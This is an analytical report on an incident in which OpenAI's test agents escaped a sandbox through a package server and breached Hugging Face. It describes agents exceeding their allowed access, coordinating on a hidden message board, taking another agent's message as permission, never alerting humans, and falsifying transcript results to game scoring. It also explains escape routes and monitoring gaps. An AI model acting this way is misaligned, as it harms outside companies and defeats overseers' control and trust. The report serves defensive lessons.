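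OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the fullest account. OpenAI is describing its own mistakes, but outsiders can check parts of the report against Hugging Face's investigation and a study of the agents' behaviour by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### What the sandbox allowed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent gets a target program and must retrieve hidden text, called a flag, to prove that it broke in. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

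To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off several protections that its customers' agents have: the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions that tell Codex to stay within bounds, and Auto-review. This made sense for the measurement, since refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It also meant that containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

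Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and other tools. ExploitGym's containers had no direct internet access. They got packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran inside its own network. Some other research workloads could also use a web cache, a service that fetched internet content under central rules. OpenAI chose this design to reduce outside access and make package installation more reliable.

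### Why a permitted server is part of the boundary

This was nominally enforced proxying, because the containers had no other route out. The weakness was that the permitted server, Artifactory, needed internet access of its own. When an agent requests a package that Artifactory doesn't hold, Artifactory downloads it from a public registry and keeps a copy. If a flaw lets the caller choose where the server connects, the caller has internet access too, even though the firewall around the container is working correctly. The firewall can record only an ordinary connection to an approved internal address.

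OpenAI now calls this transitive access. An operator can look for it by listing every service the agent can reach, then every system those services can reach, and so on. Even with only three services on a sandbox's allowlist, the agent is one flaw away from 30 more systems if each service can contact ten others.

Artifactory also connected the agents to each other, because many of them used the same server and it stored items and showed them to later callers. An agent that could add anything to the server, even just a name, could leave a message for the next agent. Cline's shared cache had created the same kind of link between two jobs that were supposed to be separate.

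A safer design would use one machine with internet access to download approved packages and a second machine with no outbound connection to serve them to the agents. An agent that took over the second machine would still have no route to the internet. Someone would have to add each package in advance, which is tedious in exploratory work but a small burden for a test with a fixed set of tasks.

### Signals and decisions from May to July

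The table follows OpenAI's report. Its last column is written with hindsight.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through Artifactory, fails, and leaves a file there | Apparently nobody | A credential that allowed downloads only |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving each other notes on the server | Apparently nobody | Separate storage for each run |
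| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access | A rule that forbidden access pauses the run and alerts the security team |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory, and a security tool reports scanning inside the research network | On-call responders trace the scanning to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | A duty to pause when agents attack anything except their assigned target |
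| 4–6 July | Agents overload Artifactory, and OpenAI repairs and rebuilds it | Responders know that somebody took over the server; their leaders do not grasp the importance of the notes | A search for other routes before any restart |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI believes it has fixed the problem | Removing the server's internet access first |
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access and find exposed Hugging Face credentials | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | A monitor reading the agents' reasoning |
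| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are | Any alert at OpenAI that led someone to end the runs |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | OpenAI knows of the intrusion but not of its own part in it | A search of OpenAI's network records for traffic linked to Hugging Face |
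| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual account activity linked to Artifactory | Responders trace it to ExploitGym | Responders begin stopping the runs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely |

The trouble began with broken tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. Four days later, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Over time, these notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The investigation found that agents had first written a file to the server on 20 April.

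The web cache also let agents do more than read. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used it to create projects on Hugging Face, with login tokens that their owners had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion. Limiting the cache to read-only requests, as operators of Codex's cloud version can, would probably have prevented the agents from creating the projects.

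On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI did what a competent security team would normally do. It took the server offline, fixed the known flaw, revoked credentials, restricted the requests that agents could make, and told JFrog about the vulnerability. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company thought this had solved the problem. But the rebuilt server could still connect to the internet. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were using it to reach outside sites again, and they had a new message board the same day.

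Wiping the server also couldn't remove what the model had learned. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI started training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, while the first message board was in use. Agents running that model built the second board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment and using tools they weren't supposed to have, and that such probing became more common as training went on. The delay after May gave the agents weeks of access and may also have made the next model more likely to look for such access.

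### A credential shared by many workloads

By design, many research workloads used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. The credential allowed writing to the server, so the agents set up the first message board without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, they used the same credential and a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights.

A shared credential hides which run did what, as happens when an agent borrows an engineer's login. Revoking it stops all the work at once, so teams always have a reason to delay. If a flaw gives the credential more power, every agent that holds the credential can use that power.

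OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. However, the rebuilt server accepted some requests from callers that hadn't logged in, and an agent used such requests to start the second message board. OpenAI should have replaced the shared credential with a separate identity for each run and made the server refuse all other callers.

Stolen credentials spread in the same way. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them for the other agents to use. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left on Artifactory. A clean-up can fail in this way if it removes an intruder's accounts but leaves the intruder's files in place.

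### Alerts that reached people but did not stop the run

OpenAI's monitors mainly covered its staff's coding agents and did not run on the evaluations in this incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but no system monitored that text. The three security alerts came from scanning, a server outage and odd account activity, which are signs of an intrusion already well under way.

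The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get further into the network, but still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack things, so the responders saw attack-like behaviour as expected. Responders to a security test need to check what the agents are attacking, and Artifactory wasn't an assigned target for any of them.

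A week later, according to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response, although a research team had seen an agent using it in May and the on-call responders had described it in June. That information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

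IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats this as the main lesson and points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The evidence supports that reading fairly well. Better software would have made the escape harder, but twice before July someone could have ended it using information already available.

Rob T. Lee, writing for the training organisation SANS, recommends giving every agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security executives and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it for that reason. His recommendation still fits the facts. An on-call engineer who has to justify stopping somebody else's expensive experiment at night will often let it run, but is more likely to stop it if the company has already given permission and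 promised not to blame the engineer for a false alarm.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw that the agent is told to use. Such programs are included because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to find the message board and join in.

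Hugging Face concluded from the agents' commands that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood who could read the agents' reasoning, report a different main motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it, so they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, this was the primary motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough because a model classified the motives and the researchers didn't check its classifications in detail.

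The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent obtained the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Impossible tasks usually make results harder to interpret, but here they were also a security problem. They are common in ordinary coding work, for example when a link is dead or a test cannot pass. An operator can reduce the pressure on agents by setting a time limit and accepting "this can't be done" as a valid result. OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping. These measures wouldn't replace containment, because a few agents with solvable tasks also used the message board.

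### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

The agents generally recognised that exploiting external infrastructure was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to take part, and one blocked a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). These misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it was authorised, then carried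 on when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. It had treated a message from another agent as permission, which is similar to a prompt injection.

No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered it. Some of those thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. With little effort, operators could give agents a simple tool for reporting problems to a person, but it probably wouldn't lead to many reports, since so few agents thought of reporting anything.

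The investigation also found that agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they thought the scoring program would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls whose recorded results are false, though the cases that the researchers found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results unless OpenAI means that agents never altered a record after the fact. The researchers found no successful changes of that kind either. The false results are another reason to keep separate logs outside the agent's reach.

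The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running the same model had joined the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI's own response was outside their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. The researchers give the start date as 26 June but confirm that nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. The account of the May warnings therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the review's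 terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

### How Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion

The agents first took over a poorly secured application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was not compromised. On 11 July, the agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process them.

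OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with this kind of test.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, averaging more than 160 an hour, day and night. SANS notes that the early probing appeared as weak signals, each too minor to escalate. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the attack by connecting several of them.

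Hugging Face closed the flaws, cut off the agents' access on 13 July, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal to shut off the compromised application. SANS says the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because leftover code from the test looked just like real malware. Rebuilding was quicker and safer than working out which files were harmless.

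The intrusion had been running for more than two days by then, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack ended partly by chance. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped running early on 12 July, and they don't know why.

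When the responders tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, so it also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

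### The five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later, a security tool reported unusual account activity around Artifactory, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The company had already revoked two of them because its intruder had stolen them.

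The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath their sandbox. With agents this fast, responders who wait to understand the problem before stopping the run can lose most of what they are trying to protect, though five and a half hours might be a respectable time for investigating a human intruder.

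OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family, but on 29 July it found another copy still in light use. To be sure it has stopped a model, a company needs to be able to quickly list everywhere the model is running.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report has a long plan of action, some of it finished and some still in development at the time.

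| Change | Weakness it addresses | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory removed from the research sandboxes | A permitted server offered a way out | Done |
| Virtual machines for high-risk code | Agents escaped from their containers | Required |
| Separate network controls on the sandbox and on the wider cluster | One flaw was enough to reach the internet | Being introduced |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and evaluations | The monitors covered mainly coding work | Required for the most capable models when they use tools |
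| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | Warnings did not lead to action | In use |
| A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Responders let the run continue | In use |
| Tools to halt evaluations by type across the company | Staff had no quick way to stop everything | In development |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page | The response depends on someone being available | In development |

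The two network layers matter most for containment. A firewall outside the package server can block the server's connections even if an agent fully controls the server, provided the agent can't also change the firewall. OpenAI says its new controls keep workloads and compromised services from altering their own network limits. It also plans to have its models regularly attack these defences, because a harmless-looking configuration change can open a gap months after the last test.

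The new 30-minute rule requires staff to show that it's safe to continue a run. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule will cause some needless pauses, but restarting an evaluation is much easier than rebuilding another company's servers.

Even so, half an hour is a long time in an attack like this one, and the half-hour starts only when the page arrives, which may be another half-hour after detection. On 11 July, the agents obtained their first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and had posted working production credentials on the message board 26 minutes later. The rule would help most if the alarm came while the agents were still looking for a way out. OpenAI eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown for the most serious alerts.

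### What OpenAI says its safeguards would have caught

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also replayed records of the incident through Auto-review and found in preliminary experiments that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

Both claims are retrospective. OpenAI says it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the deployed version. Like the replay of the long-running model's failures, this tests the safeguards only on behaviour OpenAI had already studied. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the same settings would have raised across its other research.

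Paging someone would have helped only if they had acted on the alert, and in June the responders received an alert and let the run continue. The page might also have come too late for others, such as the Modal customer whose application the agents took over on 9 July, almost two days before the first breach at Hugging Face.

Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in the replay, but that doesn't mean it would have prevented the attack. In a live session, an agent would have tried something else after a refusal, which a replay can't capture. Early refusals could also have ended the whole chain, so the replay may equally understate the benefit.

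OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT. But reducing the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven might not have prevented the breach. The agents shared what they found, and a single agent found both the 14 credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

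### An ordinary failure or a new kind of threat

Many security specialists saw familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are not new: isolating whatever runs code, limiting privileges, using short-lived credentials and monitoring machine accounts. It adds that the operator used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

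The incident involved weaknesses that would be a problem in any company: a package server with internet access, a credential shared by many workloads and an alert that nobody acted on. Ordinary controls worked where they were in place. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained credentials for a Hugging Face server, but those credentials had such narrow permissions that the agent's attempts to reach further into the system failed.

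Others think the models' abilities have changed the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the independent investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and, according to CyberScoop, concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem goes beyond one badly configured server at OpenAI.

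The strongest evidence for this second view came after the repairs in early July. The server had been rebuilt and its known flaw fixed, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet through weaknesses that OpenAI hadn't known about. Patching one hole at a time works against an attacker who needs weeks to find the next, but much less well against hundreds of agents that search in parallel and share what they find.

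OpenAI has an interest in the second view, because the company looks less careless if the threat was unprecedented. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the United States isn't prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

The two views lead to nearly the same advice. The ordinary measures would probably have prevented this intrusion, above all a package server with no route to the internet and a decision to stop the run in May or June. The models' abilities affect how much an operator can rely on any one of those measures. A company that runs a typical coding agent on a well-maintained package server can reasonably fix flaws as they become known, but one that tests highly persistent models with their safeguards off should assume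 that every service the models can reach has an undiscovered flaw, and put a second barrier behind each service.
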